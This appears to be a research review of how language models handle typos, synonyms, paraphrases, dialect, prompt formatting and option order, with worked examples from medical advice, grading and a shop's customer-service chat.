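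People make mistakes in writing for reasons other than mistyping. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) imitates people who spell by ear, learners who simplify phrases, and people who write casually to save effort. It also combines these errors, since someone who is still learning English probably makes mistakes in both spelling and phrasing. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) tests a similar problem in Japanese. Japanese users generally type a word's sound and then choose the characters from a list, so they can pick the wrong word even when they type the sound correctly.

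People also correct some of their typos before they send a message. *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (2025) therefore distinguishes typing without correction, with manual correction, and with autocorrect. Only typing without correction shows the full range of slips, so a test that includes them all exaggerates how many reach a model. Autocorrect reduces the number further, but it can also turn a harmless slip into a different word.

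### How often do users make mistakes?

How much errors in users' text matter depends heavily on what counts as an error. *VicSim* (2025) studied chats in which people report incidents and found that fewer than 6% of users' messages were free of errors. But it counted missing punctuation, abbreviations and sentence fragments as errors. Punctuation errors were the most common, and one like a missing full stop is unlikely to confuse a language model.

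*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) cites an estimate from a 2004 paper on search engines that about 14% of health search queries contain typos. The rate for chat messages could be higher because they are longer than search queries, or lower because autocorrect has become much more common since 2004. The 14% figure is therefore a reasonable but rough starting guess for the share of chat messages that contain misspellings.

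Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, ran a grammar checker over 1,000 real conversations with language models from two public collections. The real users had an error rate of 9.17. When GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 played the users, their rates were between about 2 and 3. But GPT-5.2 scored 9.91 with one of its two prompts, so the results don't prove that people make three to five times as many mistakes as models. Either GPT-5.2 was imitating careless typing, or the checker was flagging things other than mistakes. The hand check in *PromptSet* showed how often a spelling checker can raise false alarms.

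Simulated users still seem a poor source of test messages, given these results. Liu and colleagues found that simulated users also wrote more words than real users and gave more context, so a chatbot may do better with them than with customers. Old transcripts from a human support desk have a milder form of the same problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that messages to human agents scored 5.3% higher for fluent grammar than messages to language model assistants. People apparently take less care when they know they are writing to a machine.

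### When half the cases hold up

Joshi tested GPT, Llama and BlueBERT, an older and smaller medical model, on health-related text. The tasks were to label the sentiment of tweets, name the type of disease in a medical abstract, and answer a question about a patient's notes. BlueBERT did only the first two. Joshi applied typos and redaction (deleting words) to the text at levels of 10%, 30% and 50%, and homophones at 10%, 20% and 30%.

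Performance stayed stable or improved in 151 of 270 cases (56%), fell by between 5% and 50% in 104, and fell by more than half in the other 15. "Stable" means a loss of less than 5% of the original score, so a model that slipped from 80% to 76.5% accuracy would count as stable, though many benchmark studies would report that as a clear drop.

The 270 cases are also not 270 separate experiments. Eight pairs of model and task, three kinds of noise and three levels make 72 settings, and the study scored each setting with three or four measures. Counting every setting once gives a clearer view:

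| Kind of noise | Better | Stable | Down 5–50% | Down more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Redaction | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

All four collapses came from redaction. In one of the study's examples, redaction deletes "icterus" and "life" from a question about a patient's "scleral icterus" and "quality of life", which makes it hard to tell what the question is about. Edits like that often don't preserve the question's meaning, so the redaction results are weak evidence about robustness.

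Typos and homophones are the fairer test, and performance was stable or better in 32 of their 48 settings. That is impressive because some of the edits were harsh. The typo edits scrambled 20% to 50% of the letters in each chosen word, and the homophone edits used the first match in an online dictionary, which turned "did" into "deed". Typos did more harm on the two labelling tasks and homophones did more on the questions about patients' notes, but the overall difference between them was not statistically significant.

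Performance tended to fall as more of the altered words were medical terms. Edits to prepositions and other minor words usually didn't affect the answers. The link to medical terms was clearest at the lowest level of noise. At higher levels, the text was so damaged that it hardly mattered which words were altered.

Typos in medical terms sometimes raised the score, though. One abstract described gallbladder cancer, and its official label was "digestive system disease". The model first answered "neoplasm", meaning a tumour. After Joshi garbled words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model switched to the official label, which counted as an improvement. But gallbladder cancer is both a tumour and a disease of the digestive system. The typos had hidden the most important fact in the text, and the new answer scored better because the label happened to leave that fact out. At least some of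 the study's 38 improvements are therefore not evidence that the model copes well with typos.

### Medical advice that changes with the typing

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, looked at individual recommendations rather than average scores. They took questions to doctors from Reddit and patient messages attached to artificial summaries of cancer cases, and changed the spelling, spacing, capitals or tone, and separately the patient's gender. Four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, advised each patient. A smaller model, Llama 3 8B, then extracted from the advice whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should visit a clinician, and whether they should get a resource such as a lab test.

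The researchers ran each message three times and subtracted the repeat-run baseline from their results. The table shows the remainder, in percentage points, for the question about managing at home.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to less care | Changed to less care, wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra whitespace | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
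| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful, dramatic tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

The last column covers only patients for whom the researchers had a clinician's verdict, so its figures can exceed those in the column before it. Every figure is statistically significant except the 1.0 for typos.

In the study covered by MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, the nine changes to the input shifted advice towards less care by about 4.6 points on average. Typos made the advice less predictable, but their shift towards less care was too small to distinguish from chance. Writing everything in lower case did push the advice towards staying at home, which is worrying because many people type like that all the time. The margins of error are too wide, however, to establish that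 lower case is worse than typos. The MIT News article wrongly reports that all nine changes increased advice to stay at home by 7% to 9%. Seven points is roughly how much more often the advice changed in either direction.

The dramatic tone had the largest effect, but it is also the edit most likely to change what a message means. A language model rewrote the messages to produce it, and a dramatic description of a symptom may suggest something different about the patient, which extra spaces would not.

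### How the average can stay the same

Gourabathina and colleagues found that overall accuracy on these recommendations did not change, even though wrong advice to accept less care became more common. An invented example shows how both can be true. Of 100 patients, half need to see a clinician and half don't.

| | Needs a clinician, told to go | Needs a clinician, told to stay home | Can stay home, told to go | Can stay home, told to stay home | Accuracy |
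|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean messages | 42 | 8 | 12 | 38 | 80% |
| Altered messages | 37 | 13 | 7 | 43 | 80% |

After the change, the model sends home five more patients who should have seen a clinician. It also stops referring five patients who didn't need to see one. Accuracy stays the same, but the new errors may harm patients' health, while the corrections spare patients an unnecessary visit.

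Noise in the text may also harm some groups more than others. Gourabathina and colleagues found about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients when the messages contained extra whitespace.

This also explains most of the apparent conflict with Joshi, who compared average scores. The answers for 5% of patients could change in each direction without changing the average. The tasks also differ. Whether a tired cancer patient should come in or wait is often a close call, so a small change in the text can change the answer, while the sentiment of a tweet or the topic of an abstract usually has many clues that point the same way.

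A second experiment by Gourabathina and colleagues did find lower average accuracy. The models had to diagnose patients from more than 1,300 cases written in the style of medical exams, either from the case description or through a simulated conversation. Typos lowered accuracy by 7.0 points with the description alone and by 6.5 points in a multi-turn conversation. The averages over all the changes were nearly equal (7.5 and 7.6 points), so these figures don't support the paper's conclusion that conversation amplifies the problem. The diagnosis task itself seems a more likely cause. Edits as different as typos, capitals and a swapped gender all reduced accuracy by about 5 to 9 points, which is odd. Something common to all the altered runs may account for part of the loss.

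Doctors also read badly typed messages, so a fair test would compare models with doctors. MIT News reports that in follow-up work by the same group, the changes did not affect human clinicians' accuracy. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how clinicians and models judge cases under the same changes of gender, style and format.

The models in the MIT study date from 2023 and 2024, and noise generally affects stronger models less. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) added typos to between one and 16 tokens in questions that each model could already answer. The larger models lost some accuracy, but less than the smaller ones. A survey, *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), found that the few studies of language models all reported a drop. A model released in 2026 would probably change its medical advice less often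 than GPT-4 did, but general accuracy scores don't show how much less often. Measuring that would require running the same test on the new model and counting the changes patient by patient.

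## How much do synonyms and paraphrases matter?

A customer can word the same request in many ways without misspelling anything. Studies of rewording cover four operations, shown here on the shop customer's message: "My kettle arrived broken on 3 March. Can I return it for a refund?"

| Operation | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Swapping single words | My kettle arrived damaged on 3 March. Can I return it for a reimbursement? |
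| Changing sentence structure | On 3 March my kettle arrived broken. Can it be returned for a refund? |
| Free paraphrase | The kettle you sent was already broken when it came on 3 March. Could I post it back and get my money? |
| Changing tone, register (level of formality) or dialect | kettle turned up broken 3 march, can i send it back n get my money |

### Words against sentence structure

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) compared word swaps with structural changes on the same questions. For the word swaps, they instructed Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite each question with synonyms, keep the meaning, leave specialist terms alone and list every replacement.

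To change a sentence's structure, a grammar parser identified the subject, object and other parts of its main clause. Fixed rules then determined which of eight transformations were possible, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one or "gave him the book" into "gave the book to him". The program chose one of the possible transformations at random, and Llama rewrote the sentence accordingly.

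The researchers tested 23 models from 2024 and 2025 on three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. SQuAD has questions to be answered from a Wikipedia passage. AMEGA has questions about 20 clinical cases, to be answered in free text. A language model marks these answers against medical guidelines.

| Benchmark and measure | Average loss, synonyms | Average loss, structure | Kendall's τ, synonyms | Kendall's τ, structure |
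|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy, %) | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (word overlap with the right answer, 0–100) | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Like Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τ compares two rankings. Ignoring ties, it is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so a τ of 0.87 means that about 16 pairs changed places, and a τ of 0.98 means that two or three did. Kostić and colleagues call the rankings on SQuAD and AMEGA brittle. For example, GPT-4.1 Nano fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD when synonyms were used. But several models already had almost equal scores, and the researchers don't report how much the rankings vary between identical runs, so some of these pairs might change places even with the same input.

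Synonyms lowered scores most on MMLU, but the ranking of models there was one of the most stable. Every model that started above 60% lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, so the order hardly changed.

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on an abstract grasp of grammar. But some of the difference between the synonym and structural results may reflect how much of the text each method changed. The synonym version can replace words anywhere in a question, including the answer options, while the structural version changes only main clauses, and only where a rule applies.

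### When a synonym changes the question

An example in the paper suggests another explanation. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the synonym version changes the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong option from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". Llama had instructions to leave names of theories alone, and a psychology student might not recognise the reworded names either. Kostić and colleagues don't report any human check of how often this happened.

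A rough calculation shows how much such damage could explain. Suppose the swaps made 16% of the MMLU questions unanswerable, and every model guessed among the four options on those. GPT-OSS 120B, which originally scored 86.1%, would lose 9.8 points, and it actually lost 9.7. Gemma 3 1B, which originally scored 38.8%, would lose 2.2 points, and it actually lost 2.7. This doesn't prove that the swaps broke the questions, because a weakness common to all the models could produce a similar pattern. But without a human check of the questions, we can't treat the 7.72 points as a measure of sensitivity to synonyms alone.

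The same reasoning weakens the finding that larger models are less robust on MMLU, where model size and accuracy loss had a correlation of 0.84. A small model that already scores close to chance has little accuracy to lose. On SQuAD and AMEGA, the larger models tended to lose less.

SQuAD is probably the fairer of the two question-answering tests, because the researchers told Llama not to alter the answer in the passage. On SQuAD, synonyms lowered the score by only 0.66 points more than changes of structure did. The passage also gives the model context that an MMLU question lacks, so protecting the answer may not be the only reason the gap is smaller than on MMLU.

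In a second case, *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), Qwen 2.5 72B marked students' short science answers. The model saw the question, a reference answer and the student's answer, which the researchers altered with a standard text-editing library. Synonym swaps harmed the marking most. Typos, scanning errors and filler words also made it worse, while paraphrases had almost no effect or slightly improved it. Deng and colleagues show the sizes of these effects only in a chart, so their order is more useful than any exact figure.

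They also examined two answers that the grader accepted in the original and rejected after the swap:

- A student wrote that closing a switch would make a motor run: "The motor will go on." The altered answer was "The alarm will go off." The new answer is wrong, so the grader was right to reject it.
- A student explained that topaz was the hardest mineral because none of the tools could scratch it. The altered answer contained the phrase "none others them same materials". The grader rejected it and claimed that the student had named quartz, which appears nowhere in the answer.

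The grader did make a mistake in the second rejection, but a teacher would have struggled with that answer too. These two cases show that a swap labeled "synonym" in a test can still change the meaning, though two are too few to tell how many of the swaps were bad.

Swapping in synonyms is riskier than paraphrasing because the tool makes many separate choices, and a single bad one can change the meaning of the text. If each replacement has a 2% chance of changing the meaning, a text with 15 replacements has a 26% chance of containing at least one that does. Many words also have no exact synonym in context. Replacing "refund" with "credit" would turn the shop customer's request for money into a request for a voucher. Someone who rephrases the whole message can keep "refund" and change the words around it.

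Even a good synonym can change accuracy, however. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested instructions such as "Write a word that excludes the letter", followed by a letter. When "lacks" replaced "excludes", the accuracy of Flan-T5 Large, a small early model, fell by 28 points on average. The larger Flan-T5 XL gained 46 points from the same edit. The two instructions ask for the same thing, so models of that generation, at least, were sensitive to the wording itself.

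### Are model-written paraphrases too easy?

Having a language model rephrase a whole question usually changes accuracy little. *Say It Another Way* (2025) tested Gemma 3 12B on MMLU questions, and its accuracy fell from 56.67% to 55.51% with controlled paraphrases and to 54.34% with uncontrolled ones. In Kostić and colleagues' test, synonyms lowered the same model's MMLU accuracy by 8.7 points, from 71.2%. The different starting accuracies show that the two tests differed in more than the edits, but the contrast between synonyms and paraphrases matches the one in the grading study.

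*PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models misuse what they remember about a user, includes a small check of paraphrasing on newer models. On 50 samples, Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate on one kind of misuse went from 36% to 34%, a net change of one sample. Gemini 3 Pro's went from 68% to 76%, a net change of four.

Researchers usually check whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning, but this doesn't establish that a customer would ever write it. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), for instance, three people judged whether each pair of reworded prompts called for the same task. Some procedures even remove what makes real messages untidy. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes how 53,966 benchmark questions were automatically paraphrased with an instruction to complete any sentence fragments, which would turn "Kettle broken, refund?"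 into a full sentence.

Models imitating users write tidier messages than real users do. According to *AutoSim* (2026), a model playing someone searching for information wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. When the researchers asked for terse messages and supplied real ones as examples, a classifier could still tell the simulated sessions from the real ones, scoring at least 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

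The sameness of model-written paraphrases is hard to see in a single text but appears across a whole set. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which people identified GPT-3's paraphrases with only 53% accuracy. The degree of sameness depends on the model. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced much more varied text when asked to vary the sentence structure of shopping queries. Three other models stayed close to their usual phrasing, and Qwen3 became more repetitive.

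*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of simulated users with people. In the study, 451 people and 31 language models played customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the customer service agent. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's messages. About 49% of its messages contained polite language, compared with 15.3% of people's. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

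That gap does not measure sensitivity to paraphrase, because the simulated customers also volunteered more information, such as order numbers, and cooperated when the agent made mistakes. The 77.8% is also the highest result among many simulators, though most of the general-purpose ones made the agent look better than people did. Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the problem by telling GPT-5 mini how real customers behave. On 50 tasks, this made some habits more realistic but lowered overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

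Model-written paraphrases are an easy test in one respect, because they leave out much of the variety in real messages. Researchers also don't usually select them for difficulty. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) points out that existing methods are designed to preserve meaning and vary the language, not to find the wordings that cause factual errors. Selecting those wordings would make the test harder but not more realistic.

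### Instructions written by people

Two older studies tested instructions written by people, but not customers' messages. For *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) asked 36 graduate students in language technology to write instructions for benchmark tasks, and compared these with instructions that the models had seen in training. According to the paper's text, the new instructions lowered scores by over five points on average, but the losses in its table, which covers five models, range from 2.2 to 5.6 points and average 3.8.

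Familiarity explains this result better than who wrote the text. For one model, a familiar instruction for a completely different task worked better on average than a correct but unfamiliar one. Current models are trained on far more varied instructions, so this kind of loss should be smaller today.

Mizrahi and colleagues tested both model-written and human-written instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote about 5,000, and a person checked them all, accepting 90% for one benchmark and 84% for another. For 14 further tasks, the team used human-written instructions that Sun and colleagues had collected. Mizrahi's team then measured how similar the ranking of the models was across different instructions for the same task, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.27 to 0.87 with the model-written instructions and from 0.32 to 0.91 with the human-written ones.

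The tasks differed, so the comparison is indirect, but it doesn't suggest that model-written instructions were the easier test. Removing the faulty instructions also barely changed the models' rankings by average or best performance. But Mizrahi and colleagues marked many answers by exact matching, and Hua and colleagues argue that such crude scoring exaggerates sensitivity to wording.

### Tone and dialect

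There is less evidence on tone alone, apart from the effect of dramatic messages in Gourabathina and colleagues' medical test. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers used less accusatory language than real ones, so a test set written by a model will probably contain too few angry complaints.

Studying dialect allows a better comparison of human and automatic rewording. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) to rewrite 1,216 programming, mathematics, logic and planning problems. The rewritten problems had to sound natural in AAVE and keep every number and condition. Other AAVE speakers checked the wording, and non-speakers checked that the essential information remained.

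On average across all the models, the share of problems solved fell from 59.7% to 52.9%. Lin and colleagues also tried synthetic edits, including inserting typical AAVE features into the standard text. These hurt performance too, but less than the human rewriting did.

| Model | Standardized English | AAVE | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% | 4.3 |
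| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answering directly | 86.5% | 81.0% | 5.5 |
| o1, which reasons before it answers | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 |

About 9 points of GPT-4o's 11.6-point loss come from 240 planning problems, which involve working out how long a set of steps takes when some can run at the same time. Its success rate on these problems fell from 78.3% to 31.2%, but the loss shrank to 10 points when it reasoned step by step. Many current models reason before they answer, as o1 does, so they may lose less than GPT-4o did, although o1's loss was still statistically significant.

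Other tests of dialect found larger losses. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) reports average drops of 15.5% on social science questions and 18.2% on humanities questions from MMLU when they were converted into African American English. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), Singaporean English and African American English lowered accuracy on MMLU by 7 to 20 points. But that range covers only questions the models had answered correctly in standard English. Scores on those questions can only stay the same or fall, so even a repeat run with the original wording might show some loss.

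In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people wrote their own messages to a retail agent based on GPT-4o. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for Americans who speak the standard dialect and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The difference remained statistically significant after controlling for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was nearly 19 percentage points, but that group included only 22 AAVE speakers. Differences between young participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were not significant.

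The participants chose what to write as well as how to write it, so dialect may not explain the whole 11-point gap. Some may have left out details or given up sooner. The scoring was also strict. A task counted as complete only if the shop's database exactly matched the expected state and the agent supplied all the required information. In a study by Zhou and colleagues using the same family of tasks, people judged 70.6% of the officially failed conversations successful.

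Simulated customers also predicted the results less well for AAVE speakers. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks into six levels by how often the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer, then compared those rates with the rates for real people. The average difference was 11.7 points for speakers of the standard dialect and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. Because each task's level came from only five simulated runs, some difference was inevitable, but this applies equally to both groups. If a shop tested its chat only with simulated customers, its forecast would be least reliable for AAVE speakers, whom it also served worst.

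## How much do the format and order of the prompt matter?

A developer can lay out the same prompt template in many ways. Suppose the online shop also uses a model to send each incoming message to the right team. The template could look like this:

```
Message: My kettle arrived broken on 3 March. Can I return it?
Teams: A) Refunds B) Delivery C) Other
Answer:
```

It could also look like this:

```
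MESSAGE - My kettle arrived broken on 3 March. Can I return it?
TEAMS -
[1] Refunds
[2] Delivery
[3] Other
ANSWER -
```

The separators, casing, spacing, list markers and option labels differ, but a person would see the same question. The developer could also list Refunds last, rearrange any worked examples, move the instructions below the message, or request the answer as a JSON object. (JSON is a standard text format that programs use to exchange data.)

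None of these changes affects which team should get the message, but some change how the correct answer is written. It is "A" in one layout and "1" in the other, so a program that still checks for "A" would reject a correct "1".

### FormatSpread and the 76 points

The classic measurement of format effects is in Sclar, Choi and colleagues' *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023). Their tool, FormatSpread, defines a set of equivalent prompt formats and searches it for the ones that perform best and worst.

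The definition treats a prompt as a series of fields with spacing between them. Each field has a descriptor such as "Message", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. A list of options also has a numbering style and markers such as brackets. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors. The tool can therefore change "Message" to "MESSAGE" but not to "Customer text", which would change the wording. The researchers chose separators and other values that people typically use in prompts, and ruled out unnatural combinations.

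Even a few choices produce many formats. Six components with four possible values each give 4,096 combinations, and testing them all on every question would be expensive. FormatSpread samples them instead:

1. It picks a random set of equivalent formats, for example 320.
2. It tests one format on a small batch of questions and updates its estimate of that format's accuracy.
3. To choose the next format, it draws a plausible accuracy for each one from the current estimates and tests the format with the highest draw. Promising formats get more tests, but formats with few results so far still get a chance.
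4. Halfway through the budget, it starts searching for the worst format in the same way.
5. It reports the spread between the two.

With a budget of 51,200 answers for 320 formats, this method came within one point of the true spread between the formats it picked. Testing each format the same number of times came within four points.

The paper's headline figure, a spread of up to 76 points between formats, comes from LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The prompt included worked examples (few-shot prompting), and the option with the highest probability counted as the model's answer. Across 53 classification tasks and several models, the median spread was only 7.5 points, although testing more than ten formats per task would have raised it.

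One of the paper's examples suggests how such large gaps arise. The model had to decide whether a passage contained a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. Its accuracy was 4.3% with a colon after "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without the colons. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the colons probably pushed the model towards one wrong label rather than preventing it from understanding the passage.

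The scoring method also affects the results, as Hua and colleagues later argued. When Sclar and colleagues made a single small format change, such as using a different separator, accuracy moved by at least five points in 11% of cases if they scored by probabilities, and in 24% if the output had to begin with the expected answer. Format also affected models trained to follow instructions. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points over 320 formats and a maximum of 56.

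There was no simple rule for choosing a good format. Separators and numbering styles made a clear difference on some tasks, while casing alone rarely predicted accuracy. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another. Sclar and colleagues think a developer can reasonably choose one format that works and keep it. The risk then comes mainly from changing the template or replacing the model.

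### Four ways to reduce format sensitivity

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) applied similar format changes to 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. It tested eight open-weight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and compared four remedies with a plain prompt containing two worked examples.

**Batch Calibration** corrects a model's general preference for certain answers. It averages each answer's score (the logarithm of its probability) over a batch of questions, then subtracts that average from that answer's score on each question. Suppose one layout makes the shop's model favour Refunds, with average scores of −0.2 for Refunds and −1.8 for Delivery. A message about a late parcel gets −0.5 for Refunds and −0.9 for Delivery, so the model would wrongly choose Refunds. After the correction, the scores are −0.3 for Refunds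 and +0.9 for Delivery, so the model chooses Delivery.

This method reduced the spread on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all of them. It needs no training and hardly any extra computation, but it works only when the model chooses from a fixed set of answers.

Template Ensembles average each answer's probability across five formats of the same question. The spread in accuracy fell on four of the eight models, but accuracy fell too, because a single bad format could lower the average.

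**Sensitivity-aware decoding** penalises answers whose probability depends heavily on the exact input. The researchers replaced 15% of the tokens at random, repeated this several times, and measured how much each answer's probability varied. They then chose the answer with the highest value of:

0.7 × probability − 0.3 × variation

**Fine-tuning on varied formats** trains the model further on questions in many layouts. The study used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Accuracy rose substantially, but the spread fell on only one model and grew on another. Adding a penalty for answering differently in two formats made both accuracy and spread worse than fine-tuning without it.

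Seleznyov and colleagues then changed the data so that 90% of the questions in each task had the same correct answer. The table shows each method's average rank for answer quality, where 1 is best.

| Method | Normal data | 90% with the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Batch Calibration | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Template Ensembles | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | 4.3 | 4.0 |
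| Fine-tuning on varied formats | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Batch Calibration did worse than the plain prompt on lopsided data. If nine out of ten messages to the shop are about refunds, a high average score for Refunds is mostly correct, and subtracting it sends some refund requests to the wrong team. Many applications have lopsided data, so the method's good result on normal data may not carry over to them.

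Fine-tuning still ranked first in that test, but it needed training examples from the same tasks. When the researchers trained on a general collection of instructions instead, accuracy fell below that of the plain prompt. New combinations of familiar format elements made little difference, but this is weak evidence for the method because it hadn't made models much steadier to begin with.

In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on tasks they hadn't seen, using prompts that differed in both wording and structure. Training on many templates usually helped, especially if each training step used only one template. For Llama 3.2 1B, this raised the score on the worst template from 0.21 to 0.36, on a measure of overlap with the expected answer. A penalty for inconsistent answers made the Llama models more consistent on familiar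 tasks but not on new ones. With every method, a gap of 40% to 57% remained between the best and worst templates. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, so these figures probably overstate the problem for the large models behind most commercial applications.

Seleznyov and colleagues also tested two much larger models on ten of their tasks. The average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On some tasks, the two large models' scores still varied by 8 to 10 points. The researchers don't report how much scores vary when the same prompt is run repeatedly, so some of this variation may not be due to format.

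Commercial providers often don't reveal the probabilities that three of the four methods need. For these models, the researchers asked each question in several formats and took the most common answer. This reduced the average spread to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with almost no change in accuracy. But with five formats, the shop would pay for five model calls per message, which is hard to justify for a gain of one or two points in stability.

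Format mattered more when the small models wrote out their answers than when a program compared the probabilities of the options. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with probabilities. Seleznyov and colleagues warn that chatbots may therefore be more sensitive than tests based on probabilities suggest. But their program counted a written answer as correct only if it exactly matched the expected answer after some tidying, and Gemma 2's apparent sensitivity almost vanished when Hua and colleagues scored answers with an LLM judge instead of fixed rules.

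### Why the order of options can change the answer

When a model chooses from a list, it may slightly favor an option for reasons unrelated to its content. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of bias. A model may favor a label, perhaps because "A" is more common in English text than "D", or a position, such as the last in the list. Moving the correct answer from A to D can't separate the two, because it changes both the label and the position. According to *GYROval* (2026), researchers still disagree about which matters more.

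A slight preference for one position can change the answer only when the choice is close. If the shop's model strongly favours Refunds, moving that option won't change the answer, but it might if Refunds and Delivery seem about equally suitable. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) supports this. In tests of four commercial models, Tamba could detect an effect of position only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. When a model gets nearly everything right, few questions are close enough for position to change the answer.

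In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on newer models. They put the correct answer to every MMLU question under A, then repeated the test with B, C and D. The table shows the accuracy gap, in points, between the best and worst positions. The questions were in English except in the last column.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples | Step by step, Chinese |
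|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 20.8 |

Asking the model to reason step by step usually reduced the gap, although it didn't help GPT-5.2. Worked examples sometimes made the gap much larger. Li and colleagues suggest that examples can introduce a new preference for certain letters if their correct answers are unevenly distributed among the letters. They also conclude that models with extended reasoning are nearly immune to position effects, but for multiple-choice questions they tested this on only two DeepSeek models. GPT-5.2's result in Chinese shows that a model can be fairly steady in English but much less so in another language.

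These gaps are between extreme arrangements. A normal test spreads the correct answers across all four letters, so a preference for A helps on some questions and hurts on others. An application usually lists its options in a fixed order. If the shop always puts Refunds last and its model tends to avoid the last option, the bias will always work against customers who want refunds.

But the effect can be tiny on easy tasks. *Maya a1* (2026) describes a test in which researchers rotated the options for Gemma 4 31B on 246 short classification items. The reported rates imply that only three answers changed. Accuracy was above 96% on all three sets of items, so the result fits Tamba's finding about close calls.

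*GYROval* recommends rotating the options as the only workable remedy when a model returns just text, since step-by-step reasoning doesn't fully remove the bias. That makes sense for a benchmark. In an application, rotating the options for each message would spread errors more evenly across the teams but make a customer's complaint harder to reproduce.

### The order of examples and instructions

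Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Order Matters* that reordering the worked examples in a prompt caused about as much variation in performance as using an entirely different set of examples. They tested GPT-5 and open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Using a small set of labelled questions, they could find an order that performed nearly as well as the best one.

The position of the examples in the prompt also matters. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) reports higher accuracy and steadier answers across ten open models and eight tasks when the examples came early. Placing the examples near the end changed many answers without making more of them correct. No position was best for every model and task.

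The order of instructions seems to matter less, at least in short prompts. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) reports that models followed instructions less reliably as lists grew longer, but an instruction's place in the list had no consistent effect. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), moving an instruction from after a competition math question to before it changed scores by less than two points.

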